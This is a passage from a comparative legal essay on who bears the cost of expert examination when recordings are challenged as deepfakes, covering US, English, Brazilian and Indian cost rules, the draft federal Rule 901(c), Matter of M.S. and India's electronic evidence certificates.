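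In May 2021 Weintraub conceded that the claim of manipulation "may not end up being accurate" (Bucks County District Attorney's Office, *Chalfont woman ordered to face trial for cyber harassing three teens*). The cyber harassment charges nevertheless remained until the first day of the trial in March 2022, so Spone had to prepare for them. Before the trial, prosecutors offered her a programme that would have erased her criminal record after six months if she pleaded guilty to harassment, but she refused (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Bucks cheerleading mom goes on trial for allegedly harassing her daughter’s rivals*, 2022).

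The jury convicted Spone of the three remaining harassment counts, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Raffaela Marie Spone* (Panella, 2023), the state appeal court upheld the convictions, relying on her repeated anonymous messages, so it no longer mattered whether the pictures were fake. Delfino's fear of a conviction on unchecked evidence therefore applies to the charges that prosecutors dropped.

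Spone had sued the police and prosecutors in January 2023, while that appeal was pending. Her lawyer argued that officers who hear of a deepfake on a device should seize the device and investigate (Courthouse News Service, *Cheerleader's mom urges Third Circuit to make police pay for faulty case*, 2025). That would have put the first expense on the state. In March 2025 the federal appeals court agreed that her complaint was too poorly set out to succeed, but said she could ask to amend the part about fabricated evidence (Chung, *Raffaella Spone v. Matthew Reiss*, 2025). By then, the courts had awarded her nothing for the cost of answering an accusation that prosecutors could not support.

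### England and Wales

In an ordinary civil case in England and Wales, the loser usually pays the winner's reasonable costs, including the cost of an expert the court allowed. But each party has to pay its own expert first.

The English rule that the loser pays both sides' costs helps people with strong cases and makes uncertain cases riskier. Suppose each side spends £4,000 on an expert and the winner recovers all of it, which is optimistic. A claimant with a 90 per cent chance of winning has an expected cost of £800, a tenth of £8,000. Under the American rule, she would pay £4,000 whether she won or lost. With a 50 per cent chance, her expected cost is £4,000 under either rule, but in England she will end up paying either nothing or £8,000. A person with no savings may well give up a good claim to avoid that risk.

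The tenant's dispute would probably be handled as a small claim, as most claims of up to £10,000 are, and the usual rule hardly applies to small claims. She would need the judge's permission to use an expert, and could recover at most £750 for each one. If she hired a voice expert outside London for twenty hours at the criminal legal aid rate, the fee would be £2,153. Even if she won, she would have to pay about £1,400 of that herself, and more if the expert charged a private rate.

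In larger cases, the court can tell both sides to use a single joint expert. The parties are normally jointly liable for the fee, so the expert can demand all of it from whichever party can pay. Sharing an expert halves the cost when both parties have money, but if one has none, the other may have to advance that party's half or go without the report.

Civil legal aid covers only certain subjects. It can help a tenant facing eviction, or a parent with evidence of domestic abuse in a dispute over children, but it does not cover most claims for money. If a case is covered, the lawyer needs approval before the work starts, known as prior authority, to pay an expert more than the set rate or to order something unusual, which could easily include deepfake analysis. Legal aid also protects clients who lose, because the court can order them to pay only what is reasonable for them towards the winner's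 costs.

In cases about children, family courts allow expert evidence only if it is necessary to resolve the case justly. The parties commonly share the expert's fee, and the loser seldom has to repay the winner. The father who proved that someone had doctored a recording of him may therefore still have had to pay his share.

A defendant on criminal legal aid does not have to pay the expert's fee if the Legal Aid Agency accepts that the work is reasonable and an examiner will work at the legal aid rate. The agency can pay the expert before the case ends if it approved the expense in advance. A defendant who pays privately and is acquitted can sometimes recover money from public funds, but generally only at legal aid rates. If the examiner charged twice that rate, the defendant would still have to pay half the bill.

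### Brazil's court-appointed experts

Under Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, the judge chooses the expert. The party that requests an examination advances the fee, and the parties split it if both request one or if the judge orders one without a request. The landlord therefore advances the fee if he says the voice note is fake and requests an examination, and the tenant advances it if she requests one to remove the doubt.

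After the appointment, the parties have 15 days to object to the expert, submit questions and name assistants of their own. The expert proposes a fee, the parties comment, and the judge sets the amount. The judge can require the fee to be in the court's account before work begins, and can release up to half of it to the expert at the start. The loser repays what the winner advanced, including the fee of the winner's own assistant.

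A party who cannot afford the case can ask for free justice (*gratuidade da justiça*), which covers the court expert's fee. Court staff or a public institution may then do the examination. Otherwise the judge appoints a private expert, and the federal or state government pays from its budget. If the other party loses and can pay, the treasury can recover the money. If the poor party loses, the creditor can collect the debt only by showing within five years that the person can now pay. After that, the debt is cancelled.

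On paper, this is far more than a poor civil litigant gets in the United States, but the official fees are low. The National Council of Justice, which supervises Brazil's courts, set them in Resolution 232 of 2016. The fee table priced many ordinary reports at R$300 to R$400 and had no separate category for suspected deepfakes. The resolution provides for yearly inflation adjustments and lets a judge who gives reasons approve up to five times the listed fee. Five times R$300 is R$1,500, or between $250 and $300 at five to six reais to the dollar. Even after adjustment for inflation, that would buy roughly one hour from a private examiner in the United States. Brazilian examiners may charge much less, but a careful analysis still takes many hours, and a skilled examiner can find better-paid work.

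A low fee can therefore lead to a superficial report or a long search for an expert willing to serve. A rich party can hire an assistant to criticise the report, but free justice does not normally provide one.

Brazil's special civil courts charge nothing at first instance and handle simple disputes worth up to 40 times the minimum monthly wage. When a case needs a formal expert examination, judges often dismiss it as too complex for these courts, without deciding who is right. The claimant can start again in an ordinary court and apply for free justice there. A landlord who persuades the judge that only an expert can settle a tenant's claim may therefore delay it for months without paying anyone.

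In Brazilian criminal cases, official state examiners do the forensic work, and the accused does not pay them. The defence can submit questions and name a technical assistant, but it has to pay the assistant itself.

In Germany, a person on legal aid in a civil case does not have to pay the court-appointed expert's fee in advance, but still has to pay the opponent's costs if they lose. A poor claimant can therefore get the evidence examined and still end the case with a large debt.

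### India's state laboratories

When Indian police send a phone to a state laboratory, the public pays for the examination, not the accused or the victim. The parties have to wait for the results, which take about two years in Uttar Pradesh. A court can generally use a government scientific expert's report without calling the examiner to testify. This saves the state money, but a defence that wants to question the examiner has to persuade the judge to summon them.

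A poor defendant can ask the judge to order a further examination, but the judge may refuse. Anyone in custody qualifies for a free lawyer regardless of income. The petition in the Delhi High Court seeks free forensic experts as well, because a lawyer alone may not be enough. Unless courts or legal aid authorities provide such experts, a defendant who distrusts the police laboratory has to pay for a second opinion.

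Civil litigants are largely outside this arrangement. A judge can appoint someone to carry out a scientific investigation and can require the party who asked for it to deposit the expenses. The winner may recover costs, but Indian courts often award far less than the parties spent. Indian women qualify for legal aid whatever their income, so the tenant could get a free lawyer but still have to pay the deposit for the examination.

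Her other option is to report the landlord's threat as a crime. If the police open a case, the laboratory can examine the voice note at public expense, and a magistrate can order the landlord to give a voice sample for comparison. But the police then decide what to send the laboratory and what questions to ask it, and she has to do without her phone while it waits to be examined. A landlord who receives a forged threat could also report it, but either of them would have to persuade an officer that a private quarrel deserves a free examination.

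### The four arrangements compared

The table assumes that each person needs one recording examined and cannot pay for it. The claimant has a genuine recording that the other side calls fake, and the respondent faces a recording that he believes is forged. Only Brazil offers both a publicly paid examiner in an ordinary civil case.

| | Poor accused | Poor claimant | Poor respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
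| **United States** | Public funds pay if the judge accepts the need. The expert may wait months for the money. | Pays first. In federal court, usually recovers only $40 a day plus travel for her own expert after winning. | Pays for his own expert. A federal judge can appoint one and make the richer side advance the fee, but seldom does. |
| **England and Wales** | Legal aid pays at set rates, if an examiner will accept them. | Legal aid pays in a few subjects. Otherwise she pays first and recovers from the loser, up to £750 per expert in a small claim. | Has the same limited access to legal aid. If he loses, he may also owe the claimant's expert fee. |
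| **Brazil** | A state examiner does the work without charge. The defence pays for any assistant of its own. | With free justice, advances nothing. The public budget pays a low fee, and any debt after losing stays frozen for five years. | Gets the same help if he requests the examination. If the claimant requests it, she or the public budget advances the fee. |
| **India** | The state laboratory charges nothing but takes its questions from the police. The defence pays for a second opinion. | Must usually deposit the expenses, unless the police open a criminal case. | Must usually deposit the expenses if he requests the examination, unless the police investigate the suspected forgery. |

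## Does moving the burden of proof move the bill?

In an invented example, a $4,000 dispute depends entirely on one recording. A full examination costs $3,000, and neither side can recover the fee. Whichever party has to prove its point about the recording has a 90 per cent chance of winning with an examiner's report and a 20 per cent chance without one. The report therefore raises that party's expected winnings by 70 per cent of $4,000, or $2,800. That is $200 less than the fee, so a party who thinks only about the money will not buy the report.

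The sum is the same for an honest claimant with a genuine recording and for an honest respondent facing a fake. Whether the claimant has to prove that the recording is real or the respondent has to prove that it is fake, the party with the burden of proof goes to court with a 20 per cent chance of winning. Moving the burden changes who is supposed to pay for the check, but in a dispute this small nobody pays for it, and the party with the burden usually loses.

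### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The US committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules has spent three years on a rule that would divide the burden between the parties. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. Furman, who chairs the committee, included the working text in the May 2026 report.

The opponent must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". A reasonable person must be able to conclude from this evidence that AI made or altered the item, even if the judge is not convinced. General warnings about deepfakes would not be enough. In its explanatory note, the committee justifies this partly by cost, since a bare accusation should not put the court and the proponent to "the time and expense" of disproving it. If the opponent fails, the judge applies the usual low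 standard.

If the opponent succeeds, the proponent must show the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the note, a witness who recognises a voice or face will not ordinarily be enough at this stage, since a good fake would fool that witness too. If the landlord made the initial showing with his phone records, the tenant could no longer rely on recognising his voice and would need independent support for the item's authenticity.

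The opponent must normally give notice before trial, so that the proponent has time to respond. Even if the judge admitted an item, the opponent could still try to persuade the jury that it is fake.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how an opponent could ever make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra acknowledged the difficulty and pointed to indirect signs, such as the device an item came from or the genuine files stored around it. But those signs are often on the proponent's phone. An opponent who can't get access to the phone, or can't pay someone to examine it, may fail to make the first showing even when the item is fake.

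The second step can be expensive for a proponent who had no reason to expect it. The papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules include a Justice Department letter about a different draft, Rule 707, which covers evidence that everyone knows AI produced. In it, the Department warned that "very few litigants can afford to hire an expert witness" as a precaution, and that the deadline for naming an expert may have passed by the time the other side objects. The notice requirement in Rule 901(c) would help proponents meet that deadline, but it wouldn't help them pay the expert.

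Capra told the committee that the draft would have changed the result in *Burnley*, the Virginia case about a recorded call, though the defendant would have had to make the initial showing.

### How the draft reached the shelf

The idea began with outside proposals. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman first suggested that the opponent should have to show that an item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent would then have had to show that the item's value as proof outweighed the unfair prejudice it might cause. That version put most of the expense on the opponent, who would often have needed an expert to begin. The second step was also odd, because an item that a judge has already found to be probably fake has little value as proof.

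Delfino wanted judges instead of juries to decide whether evidence is authentic, because studies were beginning to show that jurors can't reliably detect deepfakes. She said the committee dismissed the idea "out of hand", according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Delfino (2025) later sent the committee a revised proposal that tried to balance rigorous authentication against the burden on litigants. Under the working draft, the judge decides authenticity at the second step, which is part of what she wanted.

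On 8 November 2024 the committee considered a rule on "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence", according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It settled on the two-step structure but kept the text in reserve. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reports that at the committee's meeting the following autumn, several judges wanted to know how common the problem was before proposing anything. That led to the survey in which only 15 federal judges reported a deepfake challenge.

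On 7 May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now and that it would study the draft further. One member said that forgeries have always been hard to detect and that offering a fake is already a crime. Another thought it would be a mistake not to prepare for material that was certain to reach the courts. The Justice Department thought the draft was not ready, while the federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish it for comment. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee above this one, asked why AI fakes should have their own procedure when other forgeries do not.

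The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the business and defence lawyers' group Lawyers for Civil Justice, the symposium's purpose is to decide whether the two AI drafts are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project and listed concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

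Even if the committee quickly changed its mind, the draft probably could not take effect before late 2029. Furman told members in May that a draft published that summer could not take effect before December 2028. The committee did not publish it, so the later date assumes the same timetable starting a year later.

### Matter of M.S.

While the federal committee was waiting, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, placed a heavier burden on the party offering a video. *Matter of M.S.*, decided on 17 February 2026, was a civil child-protection case from Erie County. The county accused a mother, M.H., of failing to protect her 14-year-old daughter from sexual abuse by M.H.'s live-in boyfriend in 2019.

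The county's only evidence of the abuse was three videos. The FBI had found them on the computer of B.W., a man in Syracuse, while investigating people suspected of trading child abuse material. B.W. told an agent that he had hacked into a home security camera, watched a lot of the footage and saved some of it.

The mother identified her boyfriend and her daughter in screenshots. A state police investigator testified that the living room matched the one in the videos, and the police found objects in the home that also appeared in them. The FBI agent said he had noticed nothing to suggest tampering. When interviewed, the daughter said nobody had touched her, but the family court judge found her tearful, whispered answers unconvincing. Neither B.W. nor the couple testified. The family court admitted the videos and found that the mother had abused both her children, and an intermediate appeal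 court agreed.

The Court of Appeals reversed, four to three, and dismissed the case. Wilson (2026), in *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*, explained for the majority that the county had not done enough to show the videos were reliable. B.W. had cut the clips from a longer feed that nobody recovered, and the FBI did not find the clips for about two and a half years. The agent had not said that he examined the files for tampering or was trained to do so. The matching room was not enough either, because people who fabricate videos usually start from real pictures of real places.

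The majority relied on *People v. Patterson*, a 1999 decision about a shop's surveillance tape. The police had collected that tape from the owner within two weeks, and an officer confirmed that it showed the layout of the shop, but the court still found this insufficient to authenticate the tape. In *M.S.*, the majority expressly made no finding about whether anyone had altered the videos. The federal committee's minutes therefore overstate the ruling when they describe the New York court as excluding a video because it was a deepfake.

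Judge Troutman objected in dissent that nobody had used the word "deepfake" in the family court, although the mother's lawyer had suggested that the video might be "heavily altered". She feared that an opponent could now raise the possibility of a deepfake without evidence and leave the proponent to disprove it. She asked how the county would "find, secure, and compensate" an expert, and thought most local child protection agencies probably couldn't afford the fees.

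Judge Singas, also dissenting, argued that 2022 technology could not have produced these videos. Singas asked what would happen if a defendant offered an alibi video and prosecutors called it a deepfake. The defendant would have to pay an expert or give up the right not to testify.

The dissenters were right about where the cost would fall, but the county may have had cheaper options than they suggested. The majority said that B.W., the FBI agent or someone else could have authenticated the videos. It found no sign that the county had tried to get a statement from B.W. The police had also seized the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them. A few more questions to the agent and a report on the seized devices might have been enough. A parent who receives a disturbing clip from a stranger would not have these options.

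Dollinger (2026), a retired judge, thought in *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York* that the court appeared to have made a new rule. If sitting judges read the decision the same way, lawyers who can afford experts may hire them as a precaution, even where a better-prepared witness would be enough. An expert could no longer help with the videos in this case, because the family court had ordered their destruction in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for permission to appeal.

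Under draft Rule 901(c), the mother would first have had to present evidence of fabrication. She had presented none, so a judge would probably have admitted the videos under the usual low standard, as Iowa's courts did in *Amyda*.

### Cheng's case for leaving the rules alone

Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that deepfakes do not require a new rule. In an essay that Capra quoted to the committee, Cheng says people trust recordings because good forgeries used to be hard to make. He expects that trust to fall as fakes become common, and jurors to judge a recording mainly by the person who presents it.

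Cheng accepts that jurors may make mistakes while they adjust. But jurors also overrate eyewitnesses and their own ability to spot liars, and the law generally deals with these errors through cross-examination, expert evidence and occasional warnings from the judge. If detection keeps up with fakery, or phones begin to attach secure markers to what they record, recordings will keep some of their value.

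Capra replies that the adjustment could take a long time, during which fakes would fool jurors. Even afterwards, he says, general distrust would apply equally to real and fake videos, so it would not help anyone tell them apart. He also calls the argument nihilistic, because it would let lawyers routinely dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Capra's point about general distrust matters most to people with little money. If jurors come to doubt every voice note, the tenant's genuine one loses much of its value because of other people's forgeries. She may then have to pay an examiner to show that it is genuine. Cross-examination and expert evidence also cost money. In the experiment by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, people tended to reject genuine video, which is a reason to doubt that jurors will adjust their trust accurately. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, the present rules are based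 on the assumption that people can tell genuine from synthetic material, or at least know when they cannot.

Cheng's argument is stronger when the challenger has no evidence. Capra himself noted that the Iowa appeals court handled *Amyda* exactly as the draft would require, without any new rule. The draft would make more difference when the challenger has specific evidence. Existing law would often let the proponent answer with a witness who recognises the person in the recording, leaving the jury to decide.

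### Louisiana makes the lawyer check first

A 2025 amendment to Louisiana's Code of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it, even if no one has objected. Lawyers who knew or should have discovered that evidence was false or artificially manipulated, and who offer it without saying so, can be punished for contempt of court and face professional discipline.

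The law does not define reasonable diligence. In a small case it will probably mean asking the client where the file came from, looking at the original phone and reading the metadata. An hour of this work could have exposed the impossible iPhone model in *Mendones*. The client usually pays for the hour, although a lawyer working for a share of the winnings may absorb the cost.

A nervous lawyer might demand a forensic report before offering any recording, and the report would not be worth buying for a client with a $4,000 claim. The duty also does not apply to people who represent themselves, like the plaintiffs in *Mendones*. It may therefore do little to stop forgeries in eviction and small-claims courts, while litigants who have managed to find a lawyer pay slightly more to offer genuine evidence.

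### Presuming that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Before 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to prove that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it served no useful purpose. In most cases the presumption saves money, since nobody has to bring an engineer to court to explain a routine phone bill.

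The presumption that computers work correctly worked very badly for the people who ran local post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office used Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system, which could show shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon evidence. Defendants needed proof of the system's faults to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records.

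Civil cases could be just as ruinous. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 and had no lawyer at the trial. In 2007 the High Court ruled against him and ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him. The court relied partly on accounts he had signed, so the presumption was not solely responsible for the ruling. But he too had to show that a large organisation's figures were wrong, and he did not have its records.

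A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed replacing the presumption with a two-stage process. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults and error reports. It would have to prove the record reliable only if these revealed a problem. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption in criminal cases in January 2025.

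The English presumption, like Canada's about electronic records, does little to show whether a voice note is a deepfake. The proposed remedy is more useful. Draft Rule 901(c) would require the opponent to provide specific evidence. A poor opponent could do this more easily if the proponent first had to hand over the original file and its history, which costs far less than an examination.

### Putting the burden on the party best placed to prove

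Several Latin American countries let a judge place the burden of proof on the party who can more easily produce the evidence. Colombia's procedural code, for example, allows this. The Argentine jurist Jorge Peyrano helped develop the idea, which is called the "dynamic burden of proof". The standard example is medical negligence. A patient who was unconscious during an operation can't say what happened, but the surgeon was there and the hospital has the records.

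Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure also lets judges shift the burden of proof, but they must give reasons and give the party a chance to meet the new burden. They cannot impose a burden that would be impossible or excessively difficult to meet.

In Brazil, for example, some consumers, many of them pensioners, discover that they are repaying loans they say they never agreed to. In November 2021 the Superior Court of Justice ruled that if a consumer denies signing a contract that a bank has filed, the bank must prove that the signature is authentic. The court relied on a rule in the code that already puts this burden on the party who produced a contested document, and on the parties' duty to cooperate. The judgment binds lower courts in similar cases.

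A bank may have more at stake in one case than the parties in the $4,000 example, because it may have thousands of similar contracts and losing can encourage other customers to challenge theirs. It can also pay in advance for better records of how each customer agreed. If better records cost $2 per loan and the bank makes 100,000 loans, it spends $200,000, or about the price of 67 examinations at $3,000 each. A pensioner who takes out one loan in ten years can't spread the cost over many loans.

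Even in Brazil, courts have held that a party who acquires the burden of proof does not automatically have to advance the fee for an examination the other side requested. But that party risks losing if nobody produces the proof, and for a bank this risk is usually reason enough to pay.

The code treats digital photographs and images from the internet more strictly. If the other side contests an image, the party offering it must provide electronic authentication, and if that is impossible, an expert must examine the image. A simple objection can therefore lead to an expert examination, which is close to what the New York dissenters feared. Under free justice, the public budget can pay the expert's fee, though at the low official rates.

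When both parties have little money, it may be unclear who is better placed to produce proof. The tenant has the original message on her phone. The landlord has his own phone and account records, and can provide a sample of his voice. A sensible judge could ask each of them for what they already have before anyone hires an expert. If that doesn't settle the question, the judge has to give the burden to one of them, and the dynamic rule does not provide the money to meet it.

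### Who gives up the $4,000 dispute

The table uses the invented dispute again. It assumes that the question about the recording decides the whole claim and that a forger gains nothing from an honest examination.

| Rule | If the recording is genuine | If the recording is fake |
|---|---|---|
| The proponent must prove it real as soon as anyone objects | She cannot justify the $3,000 fee and has a 20% chance. | The forger has no good proof and usually loses. |
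| The opponent must prove it fake | She usually wins without paying for a report. | He cannot justify the fee and has a 20% chance. |
| Draft Rule 901(c), when the opponent has cheap, specific evidence | An innocent oddity in the file can leave her facing the $3,000 fee, and she gives up. | He makes the initial showing, and the forger usually fails at the second step. |
| Draft Rule 901(c), when only a full examination would reveal anything | The opponent has nothing to show, so she usually wins without paying. | He gives up at the first step. |

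Someone who gives up the examination may also settle. A claimant with a genuine recording and a 20 per cent chance of winning a $4,000 claim can expect to recover $800 on average, so she might accept any offer above that. A respondent who faces a fake and has the same chance of winning can expect to lose $3,200, so he might pay a forger $3,000 to settle.

These results depend on the fee being slightly too high for the size of the claim. At these odds, the report becomes worth buying once the claim exceeds about $4,286, which is $3,000 divided by 0.7. Above that figure, moving the burden does move the bill, provided that the person who now bears the burden can afford the report.

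A cheaper first check changes more than a new burden would. Suppose an examiner charges $500 for a short letter on the file's metadata and structure. If the letter raises an honest party's chance from 20 to 60 per cent, it is worth 40 per cent of $4,000, or $1,600, so the party buys it. The full examination would add another 30 points, worth $1,200, but costs $3,000. The honest party stops at the first check and has a 60 per cent chance, whichever side has the burden.

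The $500 check would fit draft Rule 901(c) particularly well. An opponent who faces a fake could use the check to make the initial showing. If the recording is genuine, the check should normally find nothing, and an opponent who made the claim only to cause trouble would have wasted $500. If the check wrongly flags a genuine recording, the proponent can afford to answer with a check of her own. This works only if the check is reasonably accurate and the opponent has access to the original file.

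If public funds paid the $3,000, the honest party would get the report and a 90 per cent chance under any of these rules. Taxpayers would then spend $3,000 to settle a dispute over $4,000. A party with a baseless objection would also have no financial reason not to raise it, so a public scheme would probably still need to require an initial showing from the objecting party.

### Why an accused person cannot have to prove innocence

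In a criminal case, the law cannot simply give the burden of proof to whoever can meet it most cheaply. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. English law has the same basic rule, and the International Criminal Court's founding treaty expressly protects the accused from any reversal of the burden.

A defendant who says an incriminating video is fake is denying that he committed the act, much like a defendant with an alibi. If he had to prove the video was fake, a jury that could not decide whether it was real would have to convict him. In the invented example, an innocent person could go to prison because he did not have $3,000. The state can also investigate more easily, because it can seize phones, demand company records and use its own laboratory.

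Under the first step of draft Rule 901(c), the accused would still have to present evidence of fabrication to make the judge apply the higher standard for admitting the video. If he presented none, the jury might see the video, but the prosecution would still have to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The committee's note reminds judges that they can stop lawyers from calling evidence fake without any foundation. If a defendant cannot afford an examiner, his lawyer might therefore be unable to argue fully that a video is fake. The defendant could testify that he never did what the video shows, but he would have to give up his right to silence.

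Judge Singas's alibi example is harder, because the accused is the one offering the evidence. Under the draft, if prosecutors produced evidence that his video was fake, he would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic before the jury could see it. The prosecution would still have to prove guilt, but he could lose his best evidence because he had no expert. Public funding for the examination would reduce that risk. Keeping the lower standard for evidence offered by the accused would also reduce it, though the lower standard would let some guilty defendants show fakes to a jury. One committee member worried about this, imagining a defence lawyer who surprises prosecutors at trial with a fake video of their main witness.

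A defendant who fails to expose a fake at trial may struggle to get another hearing. In *Bryan v. City of Philadelphia* (2026), described in Capra's memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a man alleged that the state had used AI-altered body-camera footage to prosecute and convict him. The federal court found that he had brought some of his claims too late and should have brought others as a direct challenge to his imprisonment.

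## What do India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa require for electronic evidence?

In India, a party who offers a copy of a recording, photograph or message must file a signed electronic evidence certificate with it, even if nobody has suggested that it is fake. The certificate describes the device the record came from and how the copy was made. Kenya and Nigeria have similar laws, while South Africa leaves most of the question to the judge. A certificate rule imposes an expense on the party offering the evidence at the start, whereas the American draft Rule 901(c) would impose nothing extra until the opponent had made an initial showing.

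### India's old certificate and the new one

India added section 65B to its Evidence Act in 2000, copying an English statute of 1968, as the Supreme Court of India (2020) noted in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar*. England abolished its version in 1995. Section 65B treats a printout or copy as a document if the computer was in regular use, was working properly and received that kind of information in the ordinary course of its user's activities. Someone responsible for the device has to sign a certificate covering these points, but they need no technical training and only have to state what they know or believe.

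Indian judges disagreed for years about whether the certificate was compulsory. In *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected CDs of campaign songs and speeches in an election dispute because they had no certificate. In 2018, two of its judges relaxed the rule for people who do not have the device. The Court overruled them in *Khotkar*, holding that the certificate is a condition of admissibility and that oral testimony cannot replace it.

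The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, or BSA, replaced India's Evidence Act on 1 July 2024. Section 63 keeps the old conditions for electronic evidence almost word for word but adds a standard form in two parts. The form appears at the end of the Act on India Code, the government's online collection of statutes.

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The party | An expert |
| Device type, make, model, colour and serial number | Yes | Yes |
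| Statement that the device was in regular use and working properly | Yes | No |
| Hash of the file, with a report attached | Yes | Yes |
| Opinion on whether the content is genuine | No | No |

The Himachal Pradesh High Court (2026) describes section 63 as modifying the "best evidence" rule, under which a party ordinarily has to produce the original. The court accepts a copy if the party files the certificate. The party needs a certificate each time she offers the record, so a tenant who uses the same voice note in two cases has to file two certificates.

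Cases already pending when the BSA came into force stay under the old Act. Indian cases can last many years, so courts will apply both certificates for a long time. Several rulings reported in 2026 concern the older certificate, which needs no expert but still causes disputes. *Mere Assertion Of 'No Editing' Can't Make Electronic Record Admissible* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the Madhya Pradesh High Court held that a party cannot replace the certificate by asserting that nobody edited the file. Manupatra's *Patna HC* (2026) reports that the Patna High Court refused to accept oral evidence in place of a certificate for WhatsApp messages.

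Family courts may be an exception. The Karnataka High Court held that they do not have to require the old Section 65B certificate for evidence such as video recordings (Gangajaliwale (2026), in *S.65B Evidence Act Certificate Not Mandatory For Electronic Evidence Before Family Courts*). The Family Courts Act already lets their judges receive useful material that other courts would have to exclude. A wife in Bengaluru can therefore offer a recording of a threat in family court without the certificate she would need in an ordinary civil suit.

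### When someone else has the device, or nobody does

In *Khotkar*, rival candidates in a Maharashtra election said the winner had filed his nomination papers after the deadline, and they wanted to prove it with video recordings from the election office. The officials who controlled the recordings would not sign a certificate, even after the High Court directed them to. The Supreme Court excused the rival candidates from producing the certificate because they had done everything they could to get it.

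A litigant in the same position first asks whoever controls the device for a certificate. If that person refuses or ignores the request, she applies to the judge, who can summon the person and order them to sign. If they still do not comply, the judge can admit the record without a certificate. She can supply a missing certificate or correct a defective one at any time before the hearing ends, though in a criminal trial the judge must make sure that late evidence does not harm the accused. The new law, the BSA, gives judges the same power to order production, so these steps should still apply.

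Each step takes a lawyer's time or a day at court, and the excuse covers only what is impossible. In *Khotkar*, the election officials refused to cooperate, whereas an expert may be willing to sign for a fee the litigant cannot afford. The court did not decide whether poverty makes compliance impossible. Under the old Act, courts rarely needed to, because an ordinary signature was enough.

If the original is lost through no fault of the party offering it, the BSA allows a copy, but whoever controls the device that now stores it must still provide a certificate. A tenant whose phone has been stolen therefore needs a surviving copy. She might certify a cloud backup, which the form lists as a possible source. If she had forwarded the voice note to her sister, the sister could certify her own phone.

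Telephone companies' call records can disappear too. The companies' licences generally required them to keep these records for only a year, and the Supreme Court warned that an accused person might be unable to test a certificate issued after the data had gone. It ordered companies to store records separately and securely once investigators had seized them. That protects people in criminal cases, but a civil litigant who waits 18 months to ask for the landlord's call records may find they no longer exist.

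A party can avoid the certificate by bringing the original device to court. Under *Khotkar*, a witness can prove that she owns or uses a phone and show the court the message on it. This costs her nothing unless the court keeps the phone as an exhibit.

The new Act may have narrowed this free route. Under the Act, an electronic record from proper custody is primary evidence, meaning the original itself, "unless it is disputed". On one reading, the landlord could force the tenant to find an expert for Part B merely by disputing the voice note. On another, the phone remains the original even if he disputes the note, because the court is looking at the device that received the message. The second reading fits *Khotkar* better, but a cautious lawyer will still get the certificate.

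### Who counts as an expert?

Section 63 requires an expert's signature without saying who qualifies. Bar and Bench's *Tech Savvy Evidence System*, a guide for lawyers, takes the word to mean anyone with the necessary expertise. But in *R. v. B* (2024), the Madras High Court held that only an Examiner of Electronic Evidence, a body or department the government has approved under section 79A of the Information Technology Act, could sign Part B. Most of the approved examiners are government forensic laboratories, many of which already have long backlogs.

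The Pune Bar Association asked the Supreme Court of India to strike down the new certificate. It argued that the hash and the expert's signature were too heavy a burden for an ordinary litigant, and that the government had approved only a handful of examiners. Three judges led by the Chief Justice rejected the challenge on 22 May 2026 in *Pune Bar Association v Union of India* (2026). They said that AI and deepfakes had made it harder to decide whether to admit electronic records and how far to trust them. They called the hash an electronic fingerprint and Part B "an additional layer of authenticity", and found both reasonably connected to the law's purpose.

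The judges were more sympathetic on who may sign. They thought it "possible to hold" that a person outside the approved list could sign, if reliable material convinced the court that the person had special skill in computer science and cyber forensics. They also said other courts need not treat the Madras ruling as binding. But they expressly left the question open because they had not asked the government for its view.

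A litigant can therefore use a private specialist and risk a dispute over the specialist's qualifications, or wait for an approved examiner. The Supreme Court's test is also fairly demanding, since a neighbour who repairs phones can calculate a hash as accurately as an expert but may not be able to prove any skill in forensics.

The Andhra Pradesh High Court seems to have made certification easier. *Self-Certification For WhatsApp Chats By Party Legally Admissible* (Verma, 2026) reports the court's view that a party's own certificate is generally sufficient for WhatsApp messages or call recordings on her own phone, if it meets the statutory requirements. This is straightforward for a case under the old Act, but the BSA's requirements include an expert's signature, so filing only Part A is risky.

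Signing can also expose the expert to harassment. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court said that litigants may not harass certifying experts by complaining to their employers (LiveLaw's *Litigants Can't Harass Experts Certifying Electronic Evidence By Complaining To Their Employers* (2026)). Many qualified people may decide that signing Part B for a small fee is not worth the risk.

### A matching copy of a fake

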